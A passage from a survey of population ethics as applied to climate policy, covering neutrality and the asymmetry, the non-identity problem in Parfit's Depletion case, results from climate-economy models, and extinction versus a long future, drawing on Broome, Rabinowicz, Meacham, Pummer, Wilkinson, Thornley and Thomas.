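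Because every major policy changes the population for centuries, Broome concludes that on this view climate change is "probably not bad, but neutral", and that working out the costs and benefits of a tax change would be pointless. He finds this absurd and rejects the neutral range. Without the range, at most one level of wellbeing can be neutral. Adding anyone above that level makes the outcome better and adding anyone below it makes the outcome worse, so the population effects that analysts now ignore may well be the most important ones.

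Discounting future welfare would shrink those effects, but Broome rejects this too. A discount rate high enough to help would imply that the killing of thousands in Caesar's Gallic Wars was far worse than the killing of millions in the Second World War.

### Incommensurability as a range of permissible preferences

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that "neutral" is ambiguous. It could mean that adding a person makes no difference to the value of the world, so we can ignore the addition, or that adding a person, taken alone, makes the world neither better nor worse. Only the first meaning excludes greediness, and he defends neutrality only in the second. In that sense, he argues, we have no reason to expect that a harm plus a neutral addition will always make the world worse.

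Rabinowicz also explains where the incommensurability comes from. Broome had complained that adding a person, unlike the choice Sartre's student faced, involves no clash between different kinds of value. On Rabinowicz's account, one thing is better than another if we are required to prefer it. If it is permissible to prefer either one, the two are "on a par", which is a form of incommensurability. People may reasonably differ over how good a life must be before they favour adding it. Each person could pick a threshold, subtract it from the welfare level of everyone who exists in each outcome, and prefer the outcome with the larger sum.

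| Threshold | Order of preference, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 5), (9, 5), (10, 2), (10, none) |
| 3 | (10, 5), (9, 5), (10, none), (10, 2) |
| 6 | (10, none), (10, 5), (9, 5), (10, 2) |

If the neutral range includes all three thresholds, all three orders are permissible. They rank the outcomes that contain Eve the same way but differ in where they place the outcome without her, so that outcome is on a par with each of the others.

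The model is consistent, but it represents neutrality in a strange way, since neither a person with a threshold of 1 nor a person with a threshold of 6 is neutral about Eve existing at 5. The first wants her to exist and the second wants her not to, even though her life would be good and nobody else would be affected. Rabinowicz also allows more cautious preferences, based on a range of thresholds, that leave some pairs unranked. These seem closer to what Narveson had in mind.

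Broome also objected that if the edges of the neutral range are vague, as they presumably are, no level can be definitely inside it. His argument assumes that if it is indeterminate whether one thing is better than another, it is also indeterminate whether the second is better than the first. Rabinowicz answers with an example from the philosopher Erik Carlson, in which two philosophers are alike except that one is a better speaker. It may be indeterminate whether speaking well makes someone a better philosopher, but the poorer speaker is definitely not the better philosopher. Broome acknowledged the strength of this criticism.

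Rabinowicz also points out that Broome's own theory has much the same practical effect. Broome thinks there is a single neutral level whose location is indeterminate. Rabinowicz compares a world of two people, at wellbeing levels 30 and 40, with a world where those two and a hundred others are all at 3. If the neutral level is 1, the second world is better, by 204 to 68. If it is 3, the first is better, by 64 to 0. So if the level could be anywhere from 1 to 3, it is indeterminate whether this disaster for the original pair makes the world worse. Anyone who rejects the neutral range because it doesn't let us condemn climate change should have the same doubts about Broome's alternative, unless the vagueness is slight.

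Rabinowicz's view has a harder problem with bad lives. With a threshold of 10, one life at −20 counts as −30, while four lives at 1 count as −36. So if 10 is in the neutral range, we can't say that adding the four people with good lives is better than adding the one with a terrible life. Rabinowicz concedes that this may seem implausible, and suggests, as he does again in *Getting Personal* (2022), restricting the neutral range to lives that are neither better nor worse for the people who live them than never existing. This restriction solves the problem, but only by implying that adding someone whose life is better for her than not existing always makes the world better. That abandons the half of the asymmetry that concerns good lives, at least as a claim about value.

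Rabinowicz shows that greedy neutrality is coherent, but not that it is much use to a government, and he leaves open how we should choose between incommensurate options. We can still rank policies that lead to the same number of people, and condemn a policy that adds miserable people and benefits nobody. But if two policies lead to populations that differ by billions, the neutral range will usually prevent us from ranking them, however much one of them harms people alive today.

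### Welfare as a conditional good

Other philosophers, including Ralf Bader, treat welfare as a conditional good, something that is good on the condition that there is a person to enjoy it. This resembles Frick's account of conditional reasons and Nebel's account of why Eve can't gain by existing. Applied to our outcomes, the idea seems to support three judgments:

- (9, 5) is better than (10, 2). Eve exists in both, so her gain counts.
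- (10, none) is better than (9, 5). Eve is absent from one of them, so her good life doesn't count in favour of the other, but Adam's loss still counts against it.
- (10, none) is not better than (10, 2). Adam is equally well off, and Eve's good life is no reason for regret.

The intuition of neutrality leads us to expect these pairwise judgments, and the idea of a conditional good explains each of them. But they can't all be part of one ranking, because the first two imply that (10, none) is better than (10, 2). A defender who gives up the second judgment returns to greedy neutrality. One who keeps all three must deny that "better than" is transitive, and then there may be no best option.

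Extinction raises a further difficulty. Extreme warming carries a small risk of it, and Broome notes that many people attracted to neutrality also think human extinction would be terrible. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Frick contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is to maximise the number of happy lives, and the other is that humanity is valuable in itself. The second would let us count extinction as bad without counting each extra person as good. But it helps little in comparing two climate policies under which humanity survives in different numbers.

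Finally, we could stop trying to put the asymmetry into the ranking. Broome suggests that it might still hold as a claim about what we ought to do. He thinks it possible that we have no moral responsibility for the size of the population, and are entitled to ignore climate change's effects on it even though those effects are very good or very bad. A government that accepted this view would need a rule for choosing policies that isn't simply a ranking.

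### Results from climate-economy models

Economists use climate-economy models to estimate how much we should spend on cutting emissions. *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy* (Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues, 2017) compares two population views in one of the best-known models, William Nordhaus's DICE. The first is a discounted version of the total view, which the leading models all use. The second is an average view, which considers average welfare in each period and ignores the number of people.

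They ran each version with high, medium and low population projections based on the UN's. The best carbon price for 2025 was 85% higher under the high projection than under the low one on the total view, but only 5% higher on the average view. A larger population produces more emissions on either view, but only the total view also counts the larger number of people harmed by a given amount of warming. On the total view, population changed the carbon price about as much as raising the annual discount rate on future welfare from 0.1% to 1.5%, a choice economists have debated for years.

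The two views also disagree about whether a larger population is desirable. Scovronick and colleagues calculated the value of each population projection under the climate policy that was best for it, setting the value of the medium projection to 100.

| Population projection | Total view | Average view |
|---|---|---|
| High | 192.3 | 99.5 |
| Medium | 100 | 100 |
| Low | 40.4 | 100.6 |

Many writers on climate recommend slower population growth to reduce emissions. On the average view, moving from the medium to the low population projection is a slight improvement. On the total view it is a huge loss, even though it would save tens of billions of dollars a year on cutting emissions.

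The average view is not a version of the asymmetry. It implies that if Adam's welfare is 10, adding Eve with a welfare of 5 makes things worse, because the average falls to 7.5. As Arrhenius and colleagues point out, it can even favour adding a few people in agony over adding many people whose lives are barely worth living.

DICE takes the size of the population as given, so it is the same whatever the carbon price. Subtracting a threshold from everyone's welfare therefore lowers the value of every policy by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged, so the best carbon price is the same under a neutral range as under the total view. (It might not be the same under a narrow person-affecting view, since a different carbon price would lead to different people being born.) The neutral range matters when we compare the population projections in the table's rows. The high projection ranks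 best if the threshold is zero, and the low one ranks best if the threshold is high enough, so the three projections are incommensurate on the asymmetry's unlimited range.

In *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*, Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2020) modelled climate policy as affecting how many people will live by changing the chance of early extinction. They used a family of views that multiply average welfare by a function of population size, with the total and average views as special cases. A stronger preference for large populations favoured the most ambitious climate policy. So did a low aversion to inequality, although in some cases this effect was reversed.

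More recent work casts doubt on whether population affects the climate much. *Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, 2025) compares a shrinking world population with one that stabilises above today's level. By 2200 the two differ by billions of people but by less than 0.1°C of warming, even on a pessimistic path where warming eventually exceeds 4°C. The difference in warming is small because changes in fertility take generations to change population size much, and by then emissions per person will be far lower. Spears and Budolfson had already argued that this demographic momentum leaves little scope to cut emissions through fertility policy.

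These results weaken the climate case for having fewer children, but they don't address Broome's concern, which was how climate change affects population. The 2025 study examines the reverse. It also compares its two futures by income per head, which leaves open whether the billions of extra lives are themselves a benefit.

Arrhenius and colleagues hope that we can often avoid that question because the rival views will favour the same policy. Their example is a programme to educate young women in poor countries, which would improve the women's lives and reduce the number of births this century. By reducing the threat of climate change, it might also add more good lives in the long run than the number of births it prevented. If so, both the total and the average view would support it, and Arrhenius and colleagues say that every plausible ranking in the literature would too. But a neutral range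 with no upper limit would not support it, because the good lives added in the long run can cancel the benefits to everyone else, just as Eve's existence at 2 cancelled Adam's gain in (11, 2).

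## Using up resources now or conserving them for later generations

Climate policies affect both how many people will live and which people will live. The second effect is a problem for person-affecting views even when the number of people stays the same. The standard example is Depletion, from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A community can either deplete or conserve certain resources. If it depletes them, people will be slightly better off for the next two centuries than under conservation. For many centuries after that, people will be much worse off, because they will have to find substitutes for the depleted resources. We can assume their lives will still be worth living.

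By then the two policies will have led to entirely different populations, because a policy on this scale changes when people conceive and with whom. Wilkinson (2023) notes in *How to neglect the long term* that Leibniz made a similar observation in the seventeenth century, though on theological grounds.

A small model has one person alive now and two later people under each policy:

| | Adam (alive now) | Beth | Carl | Dina | Evan |
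|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | 8 | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| Conservation | 7 | – | – | 8 | 8 |

This is the non-identity problem again. Beth and Carl do badly compared with Dina and Evan, but Depletion didn't make them worse off. Adam is the only person who is better off under one policy than under the other, and that policy is Depletion.

### Accepting that we may deplete

Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, classifies these views by their verdict on a simpler choice, between creating Amy with a barely good life at 1 and creating Bobby with a wonderful life at 100. Narrow views permit us to create Amy, and wide views require us to create Bobby. (The separate distinction between hard and soft views, about imposing costs on existing people merely to create happy ones, matters more for extinction.)

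On a narrow view, Beth's and Carl's lives give us no reason against Depletion as long as they are worth living. If their welfare were −3 instead of 3, the asymmetry's clause about bad lives would apply, and Depletion would be much harder to defend.

A narrow view may even favour Depletion. Adam is better off under it, which is a reason to choose it, and no one's interests count against it. Adam could presumably give up his own benefit if the choice were his. But a government that conserved resources would make him worse off without making anyone else better off than they would have been. Wilkinson cites two critics of longtermism, Setiya and Plant, who use this kind of argument.

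Philosophers have often treated the narrow verdict as a refutation of any theory that implies it, but Thornley lists eight who now accept it. One of them, David Boonin, defends it at length in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014). Applied to Depletion, his reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Depletion doesn't make Beth or Carl worse off than they would otherwise have been.
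2. An act harms someone only if it makes that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
3. Depletion doesn't harm anybody else either.
4. An act that harms nobody wrongs nobody, and an act that wrongs nobody isn't wrong.

Each step is plausible, and Boonin argues that it is better to accept the conclusion than to deny any of them. A defender can also question the source of our disapproval of Depletion. Parfit considered a fourteen-year-old girl who has a child now instead of waiting until she could give a child a better start. He observed that we first object that her decision will probably be worse for her child, but this objection rests on a mistake about who would exist. We may be making the same mistake about Depletion if we imagine our descendants as a fixed group whose living standards depend on our choice. Still, many people object to Depletion even after someone points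 out the mistake.

Risberg, in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, objects that Boonin's reasoning implies we may create a person whose life is not worth living even when we could have created a different person with a very good life. Narveson's argument faced a similar difficulty. A narrow theorist who wants to keep the asymmetry therefore needs a reason against creating miserable people that doesn't depend on comparing their lives with non-existence. Such a reason might also apply to the bad parts of good lives, a possibility Pummer develops.

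### Treating different people as if they were the same

Parfit responded in 1984 with the No-Difference View, which holds that it makes no moral difference whether the people who would be worse off under one choice are the same people who would be better off under the other. He imagined two medical programmes, only one of which we can afford. The first would test pregnant women for a disorder and treat it before it harmed the child. The second would test women who were hoping to conceive and advise those with a temporary disorder to wait two months. Either programme would result in a thousand children a year being born healthy instead of disabled, but under the second they would be different children from those who would otherwise have been born. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile.

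On this view, Conservation's benefit to later people counts as much as if Beth and Carl themselves had gone from 3 to 8. Many people share the judgment about the medical programmes, but it covers only cases in which the same number of people would exist either way. If Conservation led to three later people and Depletion to two, we would also have to decide how much weight to give the extra person.

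Parfit (2017) later proposed a "Wide Dual Principle", based on both the sum of benefits and how much each person benefits. Under this principle, a life worth living benefits the person who lives it, even though never existing would not have been worse for that person. Dina and Evan therefore receive larger benefits than Beth and Carl, which explains what is wrong with Depletion. But an additional person's happiness also counts as a benefit, so anyone who accepts the asymmetry would have to explain why we aren't required to provide it.

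Meacham's theory, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, keeps the asymmetry and also applies when the options would produce different numbers of people. The harm to each person in an outcome is the gap between their welfare in that outcome and the highest welfare they have under any available option, counting non-existence as zero for this purpose. An option is permissible if no other option does less total harm.

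By itself this gives the narrow verdict, since Beth is already at the highest level available to her. Meacham therefore changes who counts as the same person. He starts from David Lewis's theory of possibility, on which "Bob could have been a plumber" is true if Bob has a "counterpart" in some possible world, a sufficiently similar person, who is a plumber. Lewis let the context determine who is similar enough. For moral purposes, Meacham replaces this with four fixed rules:

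1. Pair each person with at most one person in the other outcome, and never give two people the same partner.
2. Pair people who already exist with their exact matches, which in practice means themselves.
3. Pair as many of the remaining people as possible.
4. If several pairings are still possible, use one that makes the harm as small as possible.

Our model pairs Adam with himself, and pairs Beth and Carl, who would exist only under Depletion, with Dina and Evan, who would exist only under Conservation. Depletion leaves Beth and Carl each 5 worse off than their partners, a harm of 10. Conservation leaves Adam 1 worse off than he would otherwise be, a harm of 1, so we must conserve. If Depletion also led to a thousand additional people with a welfare of 3, they would make no difference because they would have no partners. However, an unpaired person with a welfare of −3 would add 3 to the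 harm.

The theory has a price, which shows up when there are more than two options:

| Option | First ten people | Second ten people | Harm when all three are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 10 each | do not exist | 0 |
| W2 | 10 each | 5 each | 40 |
| W3 | 9 each | 9 each | 10 |

If only W1 and W2 are available, both are permissible. Between W2 and W3 we must choose W3, and between W1 and W3 we must choose W1. Each verdict is intuitive, but no single ranking can produce all three. Meacham accepts this. When all three options are available, his theory requires W1, so adding W3 makes it wrong to choose W2, although we could have chosen either W1 or W2 without it. He keeps transitivity but holds that the ranking of what we ought to choose depends on which options are available.

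According to *Critical summary of Meacham's "Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations"*, Hilary Greaves called Meacham's theory the best she had seen in a person-affecting spirit. But the theory may be person-affecting only in spirit, because Dina is not Beth, and pairing them doesn't give Beth a complaint that she lacked before. Meacham allows that we might describe his view as merely "person-affecting-ish", and thinks it worth having if it solves the problems. That is reasonable, but the theory then loses some of its explanatory power, because it no longer minimises harm in the ordinary sense.

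### Counting the suffering inside good lives

Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, gets a similar verdict in many cases without pairing anybody. He looks at what a life contains as well as its overall level, and makes three main claims:

- The suffering in a life gives us a requiring reason not to create it, even if the life as a whole is well worth living.
- The happiness in a life gives us no requiring reason to create it.
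- The happiness does give us a permitting reason, but only to the extent that creating this person brings about more happiness than the alternative would.

An act is wrong if, on balance, we have a requiring reason to do something else and the permitting reasons for the act are too weak to overcome it. Suppose we can create nobody, create Amy with sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering, or create Bobby with sixty years of happiness and no suffering. If we couldn't create Bobby, Amy's happiness would permit us to create her despite her suffering. But she would be no happier than Bobby, so nothing permits us to create her instead of him. Creating her is therefore wrong, though we may still create nobody.

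Pummer applies this to a case modelled on Depletion, in which cutting carbon emissions would be slightly worse for everyone alive now but much better for the trillions of people living two centuries or more from now. His conclusion depends on why the later lives would go less well without the cuts. The table omits Adam's interests.

| Each later life under Depletion | Each later life under Conservation | May we deplete? |
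|---|---|---|
| 60 years of happiness, 6 months of suffering | 60 years of happiness, no suffering | no |
| 40 years of happiness, no suffering | 60 years of happiness, no suffering | yes |
| 40 years of happiness, 6 months of suffering | 60 years of happiness, 6 months of suffering | no |

Pummer defends the verdict in the second row by asking us to imagine Amy's life in detail. She would appear on a distant planet as a fully grown adult, enjoy food, scenery and mathematics, and never be in pain, frustrated or even mildly bored. He thinks that most people who already accept the asymmetry will, once they picture this clearly, no longer find it wrong to create her instead of Bobby. Aaron's theory, on which falling short of what a life could be is itself bad, would condemn Depletion here too. Pummer objects that such theories demand too much. In his example, opening your fridge to get a slice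 of watermelon would also create someone who lived for one contented day and died peacefully watching the sunset. He thinks it is permissible to open the fridge, and suspects that shortfall theories imply otherwise.

The third row needs an additional principle, since the suffering is the same on both sides. Pummer suggests that a person's happiness can "silence" the reason her own suffering gives us not to create her, meaning weaken or remove it. We may create Bobby instead of Amy because of his extra twenty years of happiness, so those years also silence much of the reason against creating him. Amy has no extra happiness, so the reason against creating her remains stronger. Longer lives usually contain more suffering as well as more happiness, for instance sixty years of happiness with nine months of suffering. We should then prefer the longer life if the extra twenty years of happiness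 silence more of the reason against creating that person than the extra three months of suffering add to it.

The principle gives the right answers, but it makes Depletion wrong for an odd reason. If we start from the second row and add one bad afternoon to every life on both sides, Depletion becomes wrong, although the later people lose exactly as much happiness as before. The reason against Depletion also can't be stronger than the one Beth's and Carl's own suffering provides, however much happier Dina and Evan would have been. So if Beth and Carl only ever had a few headaches, Adam's small gain might be enough to make Depletion permissible.

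Real depletion would probably involve much hunger, illness and conflict, so Pummer can say there is moral pressure to conserve in most realistic cases. He leaves open how to add up reasons across large numbers of people and how to weigh them against benefits to people who exist anyway. Depletion might also lead to a much larger population with more happiness in total, which would give us a permitting reason to deplete. His view has a clear advantage over a purely narrow one because, even in the second row, Dina's and Evan's extra happiness can permit a government to conserve resources at Adam's expense.

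### A proof that conserving is better

Pummer makes no claim about which outcome is better, and he denies that we are under moral pressure to promote value as such. Wilkinson's subject is value. Many critics reject longtermism on moral grounds alone, however large the future may be and however good our chances of improving it. Wilkinson asks what they must give up in order to deny that an outcome like Conservation can ever be better than one like Depletion. Three premises are enough to prove that it can:

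- *Anonymity.* If two outcomes contain the same number of people at the same welfare levels, they are equally good, whoever those people are.
- *Same-Person Pareto.* If two outcomes contain exactly the same people, and one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better.
- *Transitivity.* If one outcome is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.

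Wilkinson's version uses only two welfare levels, but it works in the same way with our numbers. We introduce a third outcome, which needn't be available to us:

| | Adam | Beth | Carl | Dina | Evan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | 8 | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| Conservation | 7 | – | – | 8 | 8 |
| Rearrangement | 8 | 8 | 7 | – | – |

1. Conservation and Rearrangement each contain two lives at 8 and one at 7. By Anonymity, they are equally good.
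2. Rearrangement and Depletion contain the same three people. Adam is equally well off in both, Beth is 5 better off in Rearrangement and Carl is 4 better off. By Same-Person Pareto, Rearrangement is better.
3. By Transitivity, Conservation is better than Depletion.

The proof relies on Dina and Evan being at least as well off as Adam is under Depletion. If Adam were at 9 under Depletion, Rearrangement would be slightly worse for him and Same-Person Pareto would no longer apply. We would then need the further premise that it is better for Adam to lose 1 so that Beth can gain 5 and Carl 4. Most people would accept this, since all three exist in both outcomes.

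Philosophers who prefer Depletion can resist the argument for Conservation in different ways. Setiya and Plant's argument that an outcome can't be worse if it is worse for nobody counts against Anonymity, because it depends on Dina and Beth being different people. They could instead reject Transitivity, as Larry Temkin does for independent reasons. Same-Person Pareto is the hardest premise for a person-affecting theorist to reject, since it expresses the idea that what matters is how good outcomes are for people. Boonin and Pummer don't have to reject any of the three premises, because their claims are about what we may do. They can accept that Conservation is better but deny that we must therefore choose it. Meacham agrees that we must conserve, but he doesn't accept that a fixed ranking of outcomes explains why.

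Wilkinson also mentions a shorter argument, which relies on the principle that an outcome is better if it has more total welfare, more average welfare and less inequality. In this case, conservation does better on all three measures. But Ralf Bader's person-affecting theory violates that principle, and so do some views that give extra weight to the worse off.

Since critics of longtermism may be willing to give up Anonymity, Wilkinson replaces it with a weaker premise, that any two outcomes containing the same number of people are comparable, so that one is better or they are equally good. Suppose that outcomes like Conservation are never better than outcomes like Depletion. We can then construct a cycle of three outcomes with overlapping populations, each related to the next roughly as Depletion is to Conservation. Each must be at least as good as the next, and the third at least as good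 as the first, so by Transitivity all three are equally good. If we improve one person's life in one of them, Same-Person Pareto makes it better than the other two. But the improved outcome is related to one of those two as Conservation is to Depletion, so it can't be better, which is a contradiction. A narrow theorist can avoid this by saying that outcomes with different later people often can't be compared. This is coherent, but it doesn't support the claim that Depletion is *better*.

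### Adding risk and larger populations

We are never certain of improving the distant future, so Wilkinson compares a sure benefit to everyone alive now with a chance of at most one in a thousand of benefiting later people. If we accept Transitivity and that Conservation can be better when its effects are certain, either of two further assumptions implies that some gamble of this kind is better than the sure benefit.

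The first assumption is that we shouldn't be "timid": a tiny reduction in the probability of a good outcome is always worth accepting if the outcome becomes sufficiently better for everyone. Many such steps can take us from certainty to a one-in-a-thousand chance, with each gamble better than the last. The second assumption is that a gamble is better if it contains the same people whatever happens and is a better prospect for each of them. In our model, Dina would have to give up a certain welfare level of 8 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of some much higher level, with a level of 3 otherwise. If we go by her expected welfare, the gamble is better for her only if the higher level exceeds 5,003. Anyone who thinks there is a limit to how well a life can go can resist both arguments.

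A third argument avoids lives of that kind and doesn't start by assuming that Conservation can be better. It needs only ordinary good lives and at least 1,001 later people for every person alive now. It uses Anonymity and the trivial principle that a world with one person is better if that person is better off, along with two further premises. The first is that our choice shouldn't depend on things that we can't affect and that are independent of our options, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. The second is that an option is better if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some. Wilkinson shows that if we add the right kind of uncertainty about unaffected people to both options, the gamble on the future is more likely to reach each level. Since the unaffected people shouldn't influence our choice, the gamble is also better without that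 added uncertainty.

So far we have held the number of people fixed, but in practice a better future may also have more people. Wilkinson extends most of the results to larger populations with one more premise, *Benign Excellent Addition*. It holds that if a change would otherwise be an improvement, the new outcome is still at least as good as the old one when the change also adds one extremely well-off person. Anyone who accepts a neutral range with no upper limit has to reject this premise, modest as it sounds. On that view, adding a happy person can mean that an otherwise better outcome is neither better than the old one nor equally good, as we saw with (11, 2) and (10, none).

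Wilkinson concludes that it is also hard to deny that reducing the risk of extinction can be valuable. The extended results support measures, such as better pandemic preparedness, that improve later lives while increasing their number. But each result compares two futures that both contain later people. The results don't show how bad it would be if there were no later people, and the asymmetry and the total view disagree most about that.

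### Thornley's dilemma

Theorists who make claims only about what we may do can avoid Wilkinson's results, but Thornley has an argument against them as well. (A separate argument, which Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, develops, uses imaginary cases in which one person divides into two.) It is directed at any view on which creating a happy person is optional when all else is equal, and it begins by adding a third option to the choice between Amy and Bobby:

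| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | – |
| Bobby alone | – | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

If we cannot create both Amy and Bobby, narrow views permit us to create either one. Thornley argues that once we can create both, every possible verdict is implausible. If we may still create Amy alone, we may reject an option that is better for her, adds only a good life and leaves the two of them equal. If we may create both, we may leave Bobby 90 worse off in order to give Amy a mediocre life, which even the total view forbids. If we may create only Bobby, then adding an option that it would be wrong to choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before. Thornley compares this last verdict to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of blueberry, then switched to blueberry on hearing that there was also cherry.

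Someone might defend creating Amy alone by arguing that creating both would harm Bobby, who could have had 100. Thornley answers that this is a reason to create Bobby alone at 100, not to leave him uncreated.

A better reply accepts the third verdict. Once Amy could have had 10, she can complain about getting 1, so the new option is relevant in a way that cherry pie isn't. Thornley objects that this complaint does Amy no good, since we respond to it by not creating her. Counting complaints without counting good lives might also make it wrong to have twins. However the parents divide their attention, at least one twin could have been better off and so can complain, but nobody can complain if neither exists. These are serious objections. Defenders of the asymmetry have already accepted that adding the option of creating Eve at +5 makes it wrong to create her at +1, but in that case we may choose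 the new option.

For wide views, the problem arises when we make two choices in sequence. Suppose we first decide whether to create Amy at welfare level 1 and later decide whether to create Bobby at welfare level 100. Each choice, taken separately, is optional. But if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, we produce the outcome that wide views forbid when we have to choose between creating Amy and creating Bobby.

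Suppose one lever creates Amy and another prevents Bobby's existence. If a wide view permits pulling one and then the other, its verdict seems to depend on a triviality, because pulling both becomes wrong if someone ties the levers together so that we must pull both or neither. If a wide view forbids the sequence, a parent whose first child had a barely good life might be obliged to have a happier one decades later. A woman who once declined to have an extremely happy child would also do wrong if she later had one who was slightly less happy.

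Thornley argues that no wide view can avoid the problem entirely. If tying the levers makes no difference, it is wrong to prevent Bobby's existence after creating Amy. If past choices make no difference either, it is wrong to prevent his existence whatever we did before. We would then be required to create a happy person, which contradicts the asymmetry.

Risberg suggested to Thornley that tying the levers matters because it removes the options of creating both people and creating neither. Thornley replies with a machine that has four buttons, one for each combination. Risberg's suggestion implies that we may press the button for Amy alone even though we could press the button for Bobby alone, and few wide theorists will want to say that. They could instead say that it is wrong to create Amy while intending to decline to create Bobby later. Thornley doubts that intentions affect what is permissible,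 as opposed to how much we are to blame.

The most promising reply is that past choices do matter. On some theories of rational choice, we should adopt an acceptable plan and stick to it, and "Amy now, no Bobby later" was never an acceptable plan. Thornley grants that past choices may matter elsewhere but asks for whose sake they would matter here. Amy's life is already settled, and Bobby's would be the same whatever we had done before. When a promise changes what we ought to do, there is normally someone we owe this to, and here it is hard to say who that would be.

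Neither half of the dilemma arises in Depletion itself. The argument against narrow views depends on someone like Amy, who would exist under two different options at different welfare levels, but after a few centuries nobody would exist under more than one resource policy. The argument against wide views applies only when an agent can create one population and then decide separately whether to create the other, and a community that depletes its resources can't also conserve them. So the dilemma doesn't stop a narrow theorist from permitting Depletion or a wide theorist from condemning it, though it makes either verdict harder to defend as part of a general theory that keeps the asymmetry.

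## Human extinction or a long and good future

Thomas compares two long-term futures for humanity. The Good Future contains 10²⁰ more human lives, all flourishing, and the Extinct Future contains no more. The number is illustrative, though similar to published estimates. Suppose for now that the choice makes no difference to anyone alive today. Perhaps they will all live full and contented lives either way, and the choice affects only whether anyone lives after them.

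On the total view, the Good Future is better by the entire welfare of 10²⁰ people. Even a minute chance of it outweighs everything at stake for the living:

1. A one-in-a-billion chance of 10²⁰ lives amounts to 10²⁰ × 10⁻⁹ = 10¹¹ expected lives, or a hundred billion.
2. About eight billion people are alive today.
3. If future lives are as good as ours, the small chance is worth 12.5 times the welfare of everyone now alive.

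Thomas concludes that if we ought to maximise expected total welfare, a one-in-a-billion chance of replacing the Extinct Future with the Good Future would justify destroying all the present population's wellbeing "ten times over".

The asymmetry permits us to choose either extinction or a long and good future. The number of good lives makes no difference, because reasons that don't require us to create one happy person don't add up to a requirement to create many. Uncertainty makes no difference either. Thomas argues that the asymmetry should also cover people whose lives would be good in expectation, so we may choose whether to give them a chance of existing.

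Thomas suggests that a defender of the asymmetry can still accept the total view's ranking of outcomes. Choosing the Extinct Future would then be permissible but gratuitous. He also treats the asymmetry as a principle about impartial beneficence only, so other reasons might still require us to choose the Good Future.

### Hard and soft views

Keeping humanity going may make living people worse off. In Thomas's talk, Adam stands for the present generation, and Eve, Cain and Abel for possible future people. Adam has a welfare of 10 if he lives alone, or 9 if the other three also exist and have good lives. On a hard view, we ought to leave Adam at 10, because he has a complaint about losing 1 and nobody has a complaint about never existing. On a soft view, we may do either. The happiness of the other three gives us a permitting reason, which can cancel the reason against harming Adam but can't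 give us a reason in favour of harming him.

Suppose a project would lower the chance of the Extinct Future by one in a billion but reduce the welfare of each of the eight billion people alive by 1 unit. If each future life has a welfare level of 50, the project adds 5 trillion units of expected future welfare.

| View | Cost to the living | What 5 trillion units of future welfare can do | Verdict |
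|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 8 billion | outweigh the cost | we must pay |
| Soft view | 8 billion | cancel the cost | we may pay or refuse |
| Hard view | 8 billion | nothing | we must not pay |

The hard verdict is less extreme than it looks, because real extinction would also kill the living. Suppose each of them would lose 40 units by dying early. On a hard view, they should each give up 1 unit to lower the risk of extinction if the reduction is more than 2.5 percentage points (one in forty), but not if it is less, however many future people are at stake. A defender could add that people may volunteer to give up more, in which case the limit would apply only to what a government may take from the unwilling.

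Many philosophers find the hard verdict attractive. Thomas cites an example from Melinda Roberts in which you can either feed a starving child or create a happy child. Clearly you ought to feed the starving child. But he isn't sure whether this is because creating happy people can never justify a cost to someone else, or because of something particular to the example, such as your power over a child starving in front of you. The hard verdict also forbids moving from a population with excellent lives to an enormous one that includes the same people but in which every life is barely worth living. The soft verdict permits this if the new population is large enough.

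There are two arguments on the other side. The first is that if good lives can justify creating some bad ones alongside them, it is puzzling that they can't also justify making Adam worse off. The second, adapted here to four people, starts from a lottery with four equally likely results. Under one option, Eve exists at level 10 on one result and doesn't exist on the others. Under the second, she exists at level 9 on every result. Roberts thinks that either option is permissible here. Now give Adam, Cain and Abel similar prospects, arranged so that exactly one of the four people exists on each result under the first option. The choice for each person taken separately is like Eve's, so it seems optional. But whichever result comes up, we are choosing between one person at 10 and four people at 9, including that same person. This is Adam's case again, and on a hard view it isn't optional.

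Soft views have a serious problem of their own. Thomas's soft theories always permit us to do whatever maximises expected total welfare. So they permit a government to ruin the lives of everyone alive for a one-in-a-billion chance of the Good Future, although they don't require it to. Many people turn to the asymmetry to avoid this kind of conclusion. Thomas mentions a version in which good lives offset losses at only half their value, but with 10²⁰ people, halving makes little difference. A defender of a soft view probably has to rely on the rights of the living to set a limit.

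Thomas doesn't choose between soft and hard views. The sacrifice that we *may* impose grows with the size of the future on soft views but not on hard ones. The sacrifice that we *must* accept doesn't grow with it on either. He works out four theories of the asymmetry and thinks it would be hard to devise a case in which any of them required the living to make a net sacrifice just to remove a risk of extinction.

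### Other reasons against extinction

In 1984, Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second, because only the third prevents all later generations. If we count only deaths, the difference between the first and second is almost a hundred times as great. Anyone who accepts the asymmetry but agrees with Parfit must find another reason why the survival of a few people matters so much.

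The deaths themselves are a very strong reason against extinction. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* argues that even fairly small reductions in the risk could be highly cost-effective, counting only the benefits to the 7.6 billion people alive when it was written. This reason is equally strong whether the future would have contained a thousand people or 10²⁰. It is also incomplete, because billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time, as Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Extinction seems to differ in that no one would outlive those who die.

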